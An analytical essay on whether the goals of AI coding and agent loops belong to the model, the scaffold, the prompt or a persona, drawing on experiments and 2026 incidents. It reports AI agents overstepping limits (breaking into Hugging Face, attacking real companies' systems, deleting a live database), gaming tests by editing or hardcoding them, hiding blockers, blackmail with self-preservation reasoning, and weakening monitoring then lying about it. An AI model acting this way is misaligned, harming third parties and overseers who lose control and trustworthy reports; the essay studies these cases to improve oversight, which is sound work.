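If the company asks the loop after the run why it changed the expected total, the answer may be poor evidence of the reason. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained the same text, so each model was in the same state in all of its runs, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he later asked for the secret choice, the models named one anyway, and their answers were spread across all ten options.

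When the prompt instead told the models that their secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Once a sampled choice was in the text, later answers matched it about 99% of the time. The models' explanations also fitted whichever option had been sampled. An explanation of the edited test could likewise be newly composed to fit the record.

This supports the assembled-system view in one respect, since only the contents of the history carried over from one step to the next. But the experiment could only detect differences between runs. It could not have detected a goal that the model had in every run, because such a goal would not depend on a note in the history.

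A single answer can also mislead because sampling sometimes picks a less likely one. Shkolnikov found that where the sampling procedure allowed a false answer at all, about one in five sampled answers was false, even when the model had rated the truth as more likely. Finding out what a loop tends to do therefore requires counting results over many runs.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts could influence the action, and Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Then they took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, and made the model answer immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the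 move that had followed the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move that had originally followed the prompt. The first tenth of the borrowed reasoning was enough to produce this effect.

So the text strongly influences the move, but it is a poor guide to when the model settled on one. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points to see which move the model favoured. The favoured move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In runs where the text stated a decision, the favoured move had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then moved that way anyway, much as a loop might note that an edit is forbidden and then make it.

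Okcu and colleagues had far less success when they changed the network's internal activity instead. Pushing it in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, which was no better than a random push. Replacing all the activity across 12 tokens worked in 20.8% of cases at best. These edits may have missed the right place, since Gilg and colleagues did control a different model's choices by changing its internal activity. The results therefore don't show that the text alone determines the model's moves. They also come from one small model in a grid of 39 open squares, so they may not apply to a coding loop.

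Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested a stated reason directly. They used a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and write sentences about their own survival as they do so. For each sentence of the reasoning, the researchers had the model continue again and again from just before it, and picked out the continuations in which the same idea never came back. Then they compared the final decisions with and without the idea:

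importance = D_KL(decisions without the idea ‖ decisions with it)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (D_KL), which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same, was only about 0.001 to 0.003 for sentences about self-preservation. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. The talk of survival therefore gave a reason that made sense of the act but did almost nothing to bring it about. The models might still have had a tendency to preserve themselves that didn't depend on those sentences.

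The company could use the same method on the edited test. If the loop wrote that the old expected total was out of date, the company could restart the run many times from just before that sentence and check whether the loop edited the test less often when that claim never appeared.

Inserting sentences by hand is less reliable. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten objections had almost no effect, but objections that the model might have written itself sometimes prevented the blackmail entirely. Okcu and colleagues, however, usually managed to change their model's preferred move by adding one sentence supporting a different move. This is probably because their model had to answer immediately, whereas the models in the blackmail scenario went on reasoning and could disregard a sentence that didn't fit.

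A cause can also work through reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, then copied parts of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. In a loop, an instruction could keep affecting the model after someone deletes it, through text the model wrote while the instruction was there. To find out whether its instruction causes the edits, the company therefore has to start new runs without the instruction, rather than delete it partway through a run.

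### Asking the model what it would do

Asking a model to predict its own behaviour may be a poor substitute for these experiments, though it would take less work. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured the behaviour of twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine evaluations that covered such things as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking policies as an agent. They also asked each model to predict how often it would do these things in different conditions. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

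Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation between their answers about themselves and their behaviour to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. The largest models were no better than smaller ones at recognising which tendencies were their own.

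In the evaluations of policy-breaking by agents, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, so there was something distinctive for each model to predict about itself, but the models' predictions were still poor. One possible reason is that they saw only the opening of what could become a long interaction. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions slightly, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

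Other studies also find gaps between how models describe themselves and how they behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as unnecessary refusals. The models' answers correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behavior, though answers about wordiness were somewhat more accurate. *AgentHabit* (2026), which compares 14 models' answers with what they did as agents on everyday tasks, also finds only partial agreement. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) varies how specific the questions are, whether the questions and the task share a conversation, and how the researchers give the model an identity, and it describes the agreement as selective.

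This suggests that interviewing a loop's model is a poor way to learn the loop's goals. It doesn't show that the model has no goals, since people also predict themselves badly. It fits one part of the persona theory well. A model that answers as the Assistant seems to draw on what it knows about AI assistants and to describe the character a little too favourably. Blandfort and Pawar found that models were less likely to attribute harmful behaviour to themselves than to AI agents in general. But if the Assistant's character also governed what the model did inside a scaffold, we would expect the character's description of itself to predict the model's actions better than it does.

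### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Replacing one model with another changes many things at once. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) targeted a single belief. They wanted to know whether training makes a model seek reward, meaning that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's output during training.

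A model that aims at whatever the grader rewards is hard to recognise, because it behaves just like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Sometimes its behaviour reveals the difference. For example, a late training version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, alongside some stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. But a model can also act on a belief about what the grader rewards without writing anything about it.

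The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain feature of the code and another party, such as the users, who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Let f be the feature, ¬f its opposite, G the grader and D the other party. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines

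grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

where rate_f is how often the output has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Including the other party is essential. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and the models inferred that whoever they were trying to please must share it, so the results did not reveal whom they were trying to please.

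Changing only the model's belief about the grader is about as close as an experiment has come to isolating what Davidson called a primary reason, the pro attitude and related belief that together explain an action. If the model then acts differently, it has something that works like a pro attitude towards whatever the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The researchers compared an early stage with a late one.

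| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing and the company's leaders want honesty | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points while the task stayed the same. A similar trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. During training, the model's choices increasingly favored the grader, while its choices between other parties changed much less.

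To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader or the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The researchers also tested a version that another organisation had trained to cheat for reward. On one feature of coding style, its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

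The documents may have changed more than the one belief. In some tasks the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them, and the trend was weaker in some programming tasks than in others. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else.

This experiment still gives the strongest support of any here to the view that a goal can belong to the model. The preference for the grader's side was not in the prompt, and it grew during training. Shkolnikov could still say that training supplied it, though OpenAI presumably didn't want a model that breaks promises to please a grader. A defender of the persona theory could say that training had turned the Assistant into a character preoccupied with passing tests. To test that, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the model playing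 a different character.

Researchers could use the method on the invented case if the model's developer cooperated. They would teach one copy of the model that graders reward passing tests, and another that graders reward an honest report of failure. If both copies edited the test equally often, the edit was probably not an attempt to please a grader.

### When the edit needs both a model and a stopping rule

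Each experiment so far has changed one thing and shown its effect. Suppose the company in the invented case runs every combination of two models, two stopping rules and two prompts 200 times each. Under one stopping rule, the model decides when it has finished. Under the other, the scaffold keeps calling the model until all tests pass. One prompt only asks the model to fix the bug, and the other also tells it to make all tests pass. The table gives the invented share of runs in which the loop edits the test.

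| Model | Who or what ends the run | Prompt: fix the bug | Prompt: make all tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model | 0% | 2% |
| A | A clean test run | 2% | 4% |
| B | The model | 4% | 6% |
| B | A clean test run | 50% | 60% |

The original run belongs in the bottom right corner, where 60% of runs include an edit. Replacing model B with model A lowers this to 4%, a drop of 56 points. Letting the model end the run lowers it to 6%, a drop of 54. Changing the prompt lowers it to 50%, a drop of 10. These drops add up to 120 points, twice the 60 that need explaining.

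The arithmetic is correct. Nearly all the edits need both model B and the repeated calls, so removing either one prevents them. This means we can't assign each a percentage of the effect. In the same way, if a safe-deposit box opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's key, nobody can say what percentage of the opening was due to the bank.

We might hope to avoid the double counting by starting from model A with the model ending the run, and adding one change at a time. With the prompt about tests, the share of edits has to rise by 58 points, from 2% to 60%. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 4 points and the stopping rule for 54. If we change the stopping rule first, it accounts for 2 points and the model for 56. The part that belongs to neither alone is the interaction:

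60 − 6 − 4 + 2 = 52 points

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write an agent as "LLM + Harness". That is a fair list of the parts, but their effects on behaviour don't have to add up in the same way.

A common compromise is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages each part's contribution over the possible orders of changing the parts. This gives the model 30 points and the stopping rule 28. It may be a sensible way to divide the points, but nothing about the loop makes it the correct one.

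Narrower questions have definite answers. If the company keeps model B, a new stopping rule would make a difference of 54 points. If it keeps the scaffold, the choice between models makes a difference of 56 points. How much worse B is than A across all of the developer's customers depends on which stopping rules and prompts those customers use. If they are spread evenly over the four combinations, B's rate of test editing is 28 percentage points higher than A's. If nine in ten of them let the model end the run, the difference is about 9 points, with no change in either model.

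Averages can hide large differences in how a scaffold affects individual models. In Gringras's experiments, scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variation across all results, but the same scaffold moved two models' results 35.6 points apart on one set of questions.

An investigator may care only about the edits that happened. The bottom right corner has 60 edits per 100 runs, and there would have been 6 if the model had ended the run. However we match the runs under the two rules, at least 54 of those 60 edits, or 90%, would not have occurred under the other rule. By the same reasoning, at least 56 would not have occurred with model A. Most of these edits therefore depended on both the model and the stopping rule.

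This is a problem for the scaffold-removal test. If the company removes both the automatic check and the instruction about tests, model B makes the edit in only 4% of runs, and Shkolnikov would attribute the goal to outside sources. But if the company keeps both and replaces the model, the rate also drops to 4%. Someone who ran only the second experiment could conclude just as confidently that the goal was the model's.

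A defender of the assembled-system view might say that the interaction proves them right, since the behaviour belongs to the combination. But two things can cause something together without sharing a goal, as a gas leak and a lit match do. The stopping rule might only give model B more chances. If B had a 6% chance of editing the test on each attempt and never managed to repair the code, then fifteen attempts would lead to an edit in

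1 − 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 60%

of runs. Model A, meanwhile, might usually repair the bug on its second attempt, which would end the run before it was tempted again. The table would then reflect a difference in programming skill. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making honest success impossible.

The company could better test whether the goal comes from the scaffold or the model by changing what the scaffold checks for, while still having it call the model until the check passes. Suppose the scaffold calls the model until the program's documentation is at least 500 words long. If model B pads the documentation with filler and leaves the tests alone, the scaffold supplies the goal, and the model contributes a readiness to meet any target in the easiest way. If B keeps editing tests that nobody is checking, the goal probably came from the model.

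## Recent incidents under rival attributions

Real incidents lack a matched run in which somebody changed one part of the loop, but developers keep records of what their loops did. After two major incidents in 2026, they also ran experiments to find out what had mattered.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of loops on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each loop had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag, from its target. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 loops, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.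 The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and left much of the reading to AI systems, which they warn were often unreliable.

| Part | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The task of retrieving the flag, and a warning that any method except the specified flaw would fail |
| Scaffold | Budgets that let some runs last for days, a lightweight system prompt and none of the usual safeguards |
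| Permissions | Access to the software store, whose own flaws opened a way to the internet |
| Model | Mostly a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate |

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that loops discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

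Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune (2026) that the model followed its goal in the cleverest way it could think of and "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". Alan Woodward, quoted in Scientific American, also denies that the system was running amok. This is close to Shkolnikov's reading of the incident, in which the goal came from the prompt.

Others fault the models. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the AI was in some sense doing what OpenAI told it to do, but still calls it misaligned. The post assumes that the prompt did not forbid stealing the answers. Wijk and colleagues later found that the instructions did restrict the method, which strengthens the case against the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a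 security problem, but now attributes it to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they describe the same tool calls differently. Someone who robs a shop to pay the rent hasn't deviated from the goal of paying the rent, but still robs the shop intentionally. In the same way, a loop could keep the goal of passing its task and intentionally break into Hugging Face as a means. In their written reasoning, the loops treated the break-in as a step in a plan, so it wasn't merely a foreseen side effect. Some also noted that it was out of scope. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". If this reasoning helped cause the tool calls, the break-in was also intentional under the description "going beyond the task's limits".

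The plan was based on a mistake. Within hours, the loops had worked out how to calculate their flags without attacking the targets. But they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI used no such check, so the loops could have submitted the calculated flags and received perfect scores. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how to fool the scorer. Of 100 loops that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other loops' records. Unlike the stampede that killed the shooter's enemy, the break-in went largely as intended, although it didn't serve its purpose.

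Some loops volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, to get information for the others. If the task had supplied their only goal, each should have protected its own score instead. One volunteered with a very large budget left, although it reasoned that its chances might already be near zero, so it may have had little to lose. Helping other loops was not part of the task. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes that the habit spread to improvised channels.

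Messages from other loops also worked as prompts. While one coordinating loop was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Loops that accepted these assignments got part of their goal from another loop, rather than from OpenAI or their own task. They were more like the friend who closes a window on request than like Peacocke's patient, because they could refuse, and one loop did decline to join the attack.

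OpenAI later measured how often models compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the scaffold and system prompt from its products could cut this rate more than a hundredfold. This supports the view that the loop matters most. But the experiment changed the prompt and the scaffold together. The product's prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, so it may have suppressed a tendency the model already had.

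Anthropic varied the model instead, in a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. OpenAI's records also suggest that training contributed. The research model's training rewarded a loop for copying a hidden answer in one case, and the model increasingly probed systems outside its tasks during part of that training. The attack may have needed both this training and this loop, as with model B and the stopping rule in the invented table.

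OpenAI could test whether training caused the behaviour by giving the same impossible tasks and scaffold to the research model and to an earlier stage of it, from before such probing became common. If both broke out equally often, the task and the loop would explain most of the behaviour. If only the later stage did, the training would be the cause. OpenAI could also tell half of the loops that an honest report of an impossible task would earn full marks. A model pursuing only the score would then stop and report, but one trying to help the other loops might not. For now, nobody outside OpenAI can run these tests, because the company has shut the research model down.

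### Real systems that models took for a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Each prompt described a fictional scenario and asked the model to find a flag. According to Anthropic's July report on three of the incidents, the exercises did not prescribe a method. The models were also told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems belonged to the exercise.

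Anthropic's assessment concentrates on three of the models:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public store that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a credential that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise's software shut the machine down after 24 hours. It concluded that it had found a sealed replica of the internet, broke into neighbouring systems and stopped when it recognised a real company.
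- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It knew that the company was real but attacked it anyway, assuming that it was part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. By September, it considered them misaligned because the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. It also regretted drawing strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them.

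A false belief can change which descriptions of an action are intentional. In Davidson's example, someone who thinks their cup of coffee holds tea may spill the drink intentionally, but they don't intentionally spill coffee. A model that believes the internet is simulated can likewise publish a package intentionally without intentionally attacking anyone real. Who supplied the belief doesn't by itself determine whether it also excuses the behaviour.

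Suppose a foreman tells a demolition worker that a building is empty. The worker knocks down a wall and injures someone inside, and the foreman's false statement excuses this. Then the worker hears voices, assumes someone left a radio on, and knocks down the next wall without looking. The statement doesn't excuse knocking down the second wall, because the worker now had a reason to doubt it and an easy way to check. If the worker would have continued even after seeing someone at the window, the action never depended on believing the building was empty.

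The false statement in the prompt excuses Mythos 5's first steps, but a working internet connection showed that at least part of that statement was wrong. The model could have doubted the rest too, but it concluded that somebody had simulated the whole internet, a belief nobody had given it. Early in the run, it wrote that uploading the package to the real store would be a real attack and not okay, then became fairly confident that the store was fake. When Anthropic showed the tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1%.

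Anthropic also tested whether the attack depended on the model's belief that its target was fake. It restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the connection was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of continuations. This suggests that some doubt about whether the target was real was enough for the model to continue, even if it wasn't confident that the target was fake.

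The internal research model's conduct is easier to excuse, because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. But it interpreted the evidence with a bias, and it stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, about two-thirds of runs would stop within 200 actions. If the decisions were strongly correlated, a run might never stop. The ten-action stopping rate was 0% when the researchers gave the company a fictitious name, and 100% when they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

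The false statement doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, since it recognised that its target was real. It seems to have acted instead on the belief that it had permission. In continuations from the original record, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate. A notice on the company's system denying permission lowered it to about 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were harmless reading. A firm ban in the user's voice lowered it to zero.

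| Model | Belief it seemed to act on | Source of the belief | How far the belief excuses the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | The prompt, then its own biased reading of the evidence | Only the first steps |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica | The prompt, then tests that it misread | Further, because it did try to check |
| Opus 4.7 | It had permission to attack the company | A similar name and a reachable address, with no limits in the prompt to correct it | Very little, because it almost never asked who had given permission |

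Plan match helps clarify one part of the Mythos 5 case. The model planned for a user at its fictional target to install the package, but outside systems installed it instead, apparently scanners that security companies use to check new software. The model then decided to use the leaked credential, and on Keil's view a causal chain is not deviant when the agent makes use of an interruption in this way. So the model entered the database intentionally, even though it got the credential by luck. But if it believed that the database was simulated, the break-in was not intentional under the description "entering a real company's database".

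Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks. This fits the view that people supplied the goal, but the models were still partly responsible, because their biased reasoning and recklessness affected how they pursued it. The scaffold also contributed. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it came last in the input, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The history that the scaffold resends seems to have made the model more likely to continue what it was already doing. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in the scaffold prevented it. The scaffold was responsible for the run continuing, but nothing forced the model to attack a third party in the meantime.

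The role of contestant in a hacking competition can't explain all of the models' behavior, though a defender of the persona theory might argue that contestants naturally treat everything within reach as part of the game. Mythos 5 also tried to cross the boundaries of its sandbox in 59% of simulated runs that involved ordinary programming and data work, while Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model, never did.

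The effect of the false belief is difficult to test safely. When Anthropic simulated a similar exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in about a third. In all of these runs, the models had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. Researchers could instead put their own machines on the public internet and vary only whether the prompt calls them simulated. If the attacks stopped without that statement, the prompt would be the main cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a similar comparison. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions. The false statement about internet access was presumably absent from that test, which suggests that it wasn't the whole cause.

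### The deleted database at PocketOS

The evidence about the incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, is much thinner. In April, the Cursor coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the storage volume with the company's live database, which also deleted the backups. Brinsa's account is second-hand and includes no reruns.

PocketOS had given the loop explicit safety rules in its prompt, which discouraged the deletion. The permissions made the deletion possible, because the access token the loop found could delete live data. Neither the scaffold nor the cloud provider's system required a person to confirm the deletion. The model contributed by looking for a way around the credential problem and using the token.

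Brinsa treats the permissions as the most important factor, arguing that the software "did not supply its own power". That is true, but permissions only explain how the software was able to act, not why it did. Andrew Ferguson of the US Federal Trade Commission has said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what people had told it to. Brinsa concedes that the PocketOS case fits this account less well, since the agent broke its written rules.

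If the loop acted at all, it deleted a storage volume intentionally. Whether it also destroyed the company's live data intentionally depends on whether it represented the volume as holding that data, which Brinsa's account doesn't establish. It may have mistaken the volume for part of the staging environment, where it was working. If so, it acted on a false belief, as the coffee drinker did, though nobody is known to have given it that belief.

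The deletion doesn't seem to involve a deviant causal chain either. The shooter wanted his enemy dead, but the loop intended to fix a credential problem and did not plan to lose the database. If the loop didn't know what the volume held, the loss was more like alerting the prowler, an unintended effect of an intentional action.

After the deletion, the agent wrote a confession that listed the principles it had violated. This is poor evidence that it knowingly broke the rules. The rules may not have been active when the model wrote the tool call, and Shkolnikov's models readily explained choices they had never made in advance. The confession shows only that the model could compare the deletion with the rules afterwards.

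If the record still exists, PocketOS or Cursor could restart the run just before the deletion, in a harmless copy of the environment. They could label the volume as live data in some continuations and as staging in others. If the model stopped deleting the volume when it was labelled as live, the original deletion was probably a mistake about the volume, but if it still deleted it, the model was reckless in much the same way as Mythos 5. They could also remove the token's power to delete. If the loop then searched for a stronger token, it would be guiding its behaviour towards the repair, and running the same test with another model would indicate how much of this persistence came from Opus 4.6.

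### An invented case: weakened monitoring

A loop might also interfere with the systems that watch it, which would be harder to attribute. In an invented example, a company gives an agent a routine instruction to speed up a slow job. The instruction doesn't mention the safety monitoring, which slows the job a little. The agent takes the instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring, and later falsely denies doing so.

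There are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have misread its instructions, in which case it meant to weaken the monitoring but not to exceed its permission. It may have known that it lacked permission but treated the monitoring as an obstacle to the task. Or it may have had a goal of avoiding oversight. All three predict the same tool call, so we can't tell from the call alone which is right.

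The company could rerun the task with an added sentence saying that the instructions do not cover monitoring. If the agent had misread its instructions, this should stop it, as the ban stopped Opus 4.7. The company could also change the task so that weakening the monitoring would not make it faster or easier. An agent that was only being persistent would then leave the monitoring alone, while one that wanted to avoid oversight would still weaken it.

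The false denial needs a separate test, because a model can give a false account of an earlier turn without trying to hide anything. The company could ask the agent the same question many times, with the record of the change visible to it, and vary whether admitting the change would end its task. If the agent denied the change more often when an admission would end the task, the denial probably served a goal. If the rate stayed the same, the model more likely got the answer wrong by mistake.

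## What each attribution means for oversight

Suppose the invented company discovers that its loop changed the expected total. Before the next run, the company could rewrite the prompt, change the rule that keeps the loop going, stop the loop from changing test files, or ask the model's developer to retrain the model. Each repair assumes something about where the goal is.

| If the goal belongs to | Evaluate | Correct first | Recheck after |
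|---|---|---|---|
| The people and the prompt | The loop under differently worded prompts | The instructions | Any change to the instructions |
| The assembled system | The complete loop, with its memory and tools | The part that supplies the goal or keeps it active | A change to any part |
| The model | The model in several scaffolds, under several prompts | The weights | A new or retrained model |
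| A character | The model while it plays characters with different aims | The training or prompt that shapes the character | A new model or a new role |

### What to evaluate

Developers often test a model by describing a situation and asking what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that this assumes both that a model's answers match what it does inside a scaffold and that its behaviour in the tested situations carries over to others. Psychologists have to justify a similar assumption, since a questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it also behave in an extraverted way.

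In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that a company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself first, then asks whether it would. A loop in a real office would instead receive chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about an update to a new model, and a folder of deployment instructions, with no question about copying. A model might answer "no" to the questionnaire and still copy itself in the office, or answer "yes" and never notice that the email was about itself.

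Whichever attribution is right, the company needs to test the complete loop, because only the complete loop changes files. The attribution affects how many loops it needs to test. Five models, four scaffolds and ten prompts make 200 possible loops. If the goal belongs to a model, testing each model in a few very different loops should reveal most of the risk. If the edits come from particular combinations, a part that looks harmless in one loop may be dangerous in another, and the company may have to test every combination it intends to use.

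Each loop also needs many runs. If a loop makes no edits in 300 independent runs, the company can be about 95% confident that the true edit rate is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 10,000 runs a month, a rate just below 1% could still mean nearly 100 edited tests.

These figures assume that the company is testing the same thing each time. Perrier and Bennett (2025) doubt this in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, continue through a run, persist from one run to the next and behave consistently. A loop may fail to meet these conditions because its model keeps no record between calls, samples its output at random and reacts strongly to small changes in wording. They recommend measuring these properties before, during and after deployment. For the coding loop, the company could reword the same request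 before deployment and compare the results. During long runs, it could check that the ban on editing tests is still in the model's input. Later, it could repeat the original trials to see whether the results had changed.

### What to recheck

Replacing part of a loop makes some of the old results unreliable. If a company evaluated its loop while the model decided when to stop, those results are weak evidence of how the loop will behave with a scaffold that keeps calling the same model until every test passes.

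A goal that comes from the prompt can survive a change of model. A company that switches to a better model but keeps the instruction "make all tests pass" should expect the same pressure on the new model, which may also be better at finding shortcuts. A goal the old model learned in training may disappear with it, but the new model may have learned a similar one if its developer used similar rewards. A character is harder to predict, because two models given the same instructions can play "a careful programmer" quite differently.

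Some replacements happen without any decision by the company. A service may route requests to different models, and a developer may update a model without changing the product name. Unless the provider reports such changes, the company won't know to repeat its tests.

### A repair that hides the problem

Suppose the loop edits tests in 60 of every 100 runs. The company makes the test files read-only, and the number falls to zero. But in 45 of the next 100 runs, the loop adds a line to the invoice code that returns the expected total only for the test's sample invoice. The test passes, but real customers still pay a cent too much.

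Three-quarters of the bad runs remain, but the company counts edits to test files, so the problem looks solved in its figures. The remaining runs are also harder to notice. A programmer reviewing the loop's work would probably have questioned a changed test, but the new line is in code that the loop was supposed to change.

Zhong and colleagues saw real models use the same trick when they could not change the tests. The company removed one way to get a clean run but left the goal in place.

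Retraining can also be the wrong repair. Suppose the edits came mainly from a stopping rule that gave the loop no acceptable way to report failure. If the developer trains the model never to change an expected total, the scaffold will still call the model again after every failed test, which still encourages shortcuts. When a price change later makes an expected total out of date, the loop won't correct it, and neither will any other customer's loop that uses the model.

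A ban in the prompt might work well for this company but leave the developer unaware of a wider problem. If the model tends to edit tests wherever nobody forbids it, other companies will keep getting edited tests, and the company that fixed its own prompt has no reason to tell the developer.

One safeguard is to measure the result people wanted in a way the loop can't influence. After each run, the company could use separate software to calculate the totals for a fresh sample of invoices. If edits to tests fell while wrong totals stayed common, the company would know that the repair had only changed the loop's method.

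### Evidence on corrections

Instructions can change a model's behaviour quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Codex users benefit from this, but a company that uses the same models in its own scaffold may not get those instructions.

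The success of the instructions also doesn't prove that the earlier prompt was at fault. Glasses correct short sight, but a lack of glasses doesn't cause it. The models may have had a tendency to present unfinished work as finished, which the instructions outweighed, or they may not have treated the obstacle as worth reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception", which suggests the first explanation. But failing to mention a missing file counts as intentionally misleading the user only if misleading the user was part of the reason for the omission.

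Training can change a model's behaviour in a wider range of situations than a prompt can. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. By contrast, training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

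This last result resembles the case of the read-only test files. Someone who looked only at the targeted test would have thought that the narrow training had worked. The result also fits the persona theory fairly well, since advice and stories could change what sort of character the Assistant is, while practice on one kind of test might teach it only how to behave in that test.

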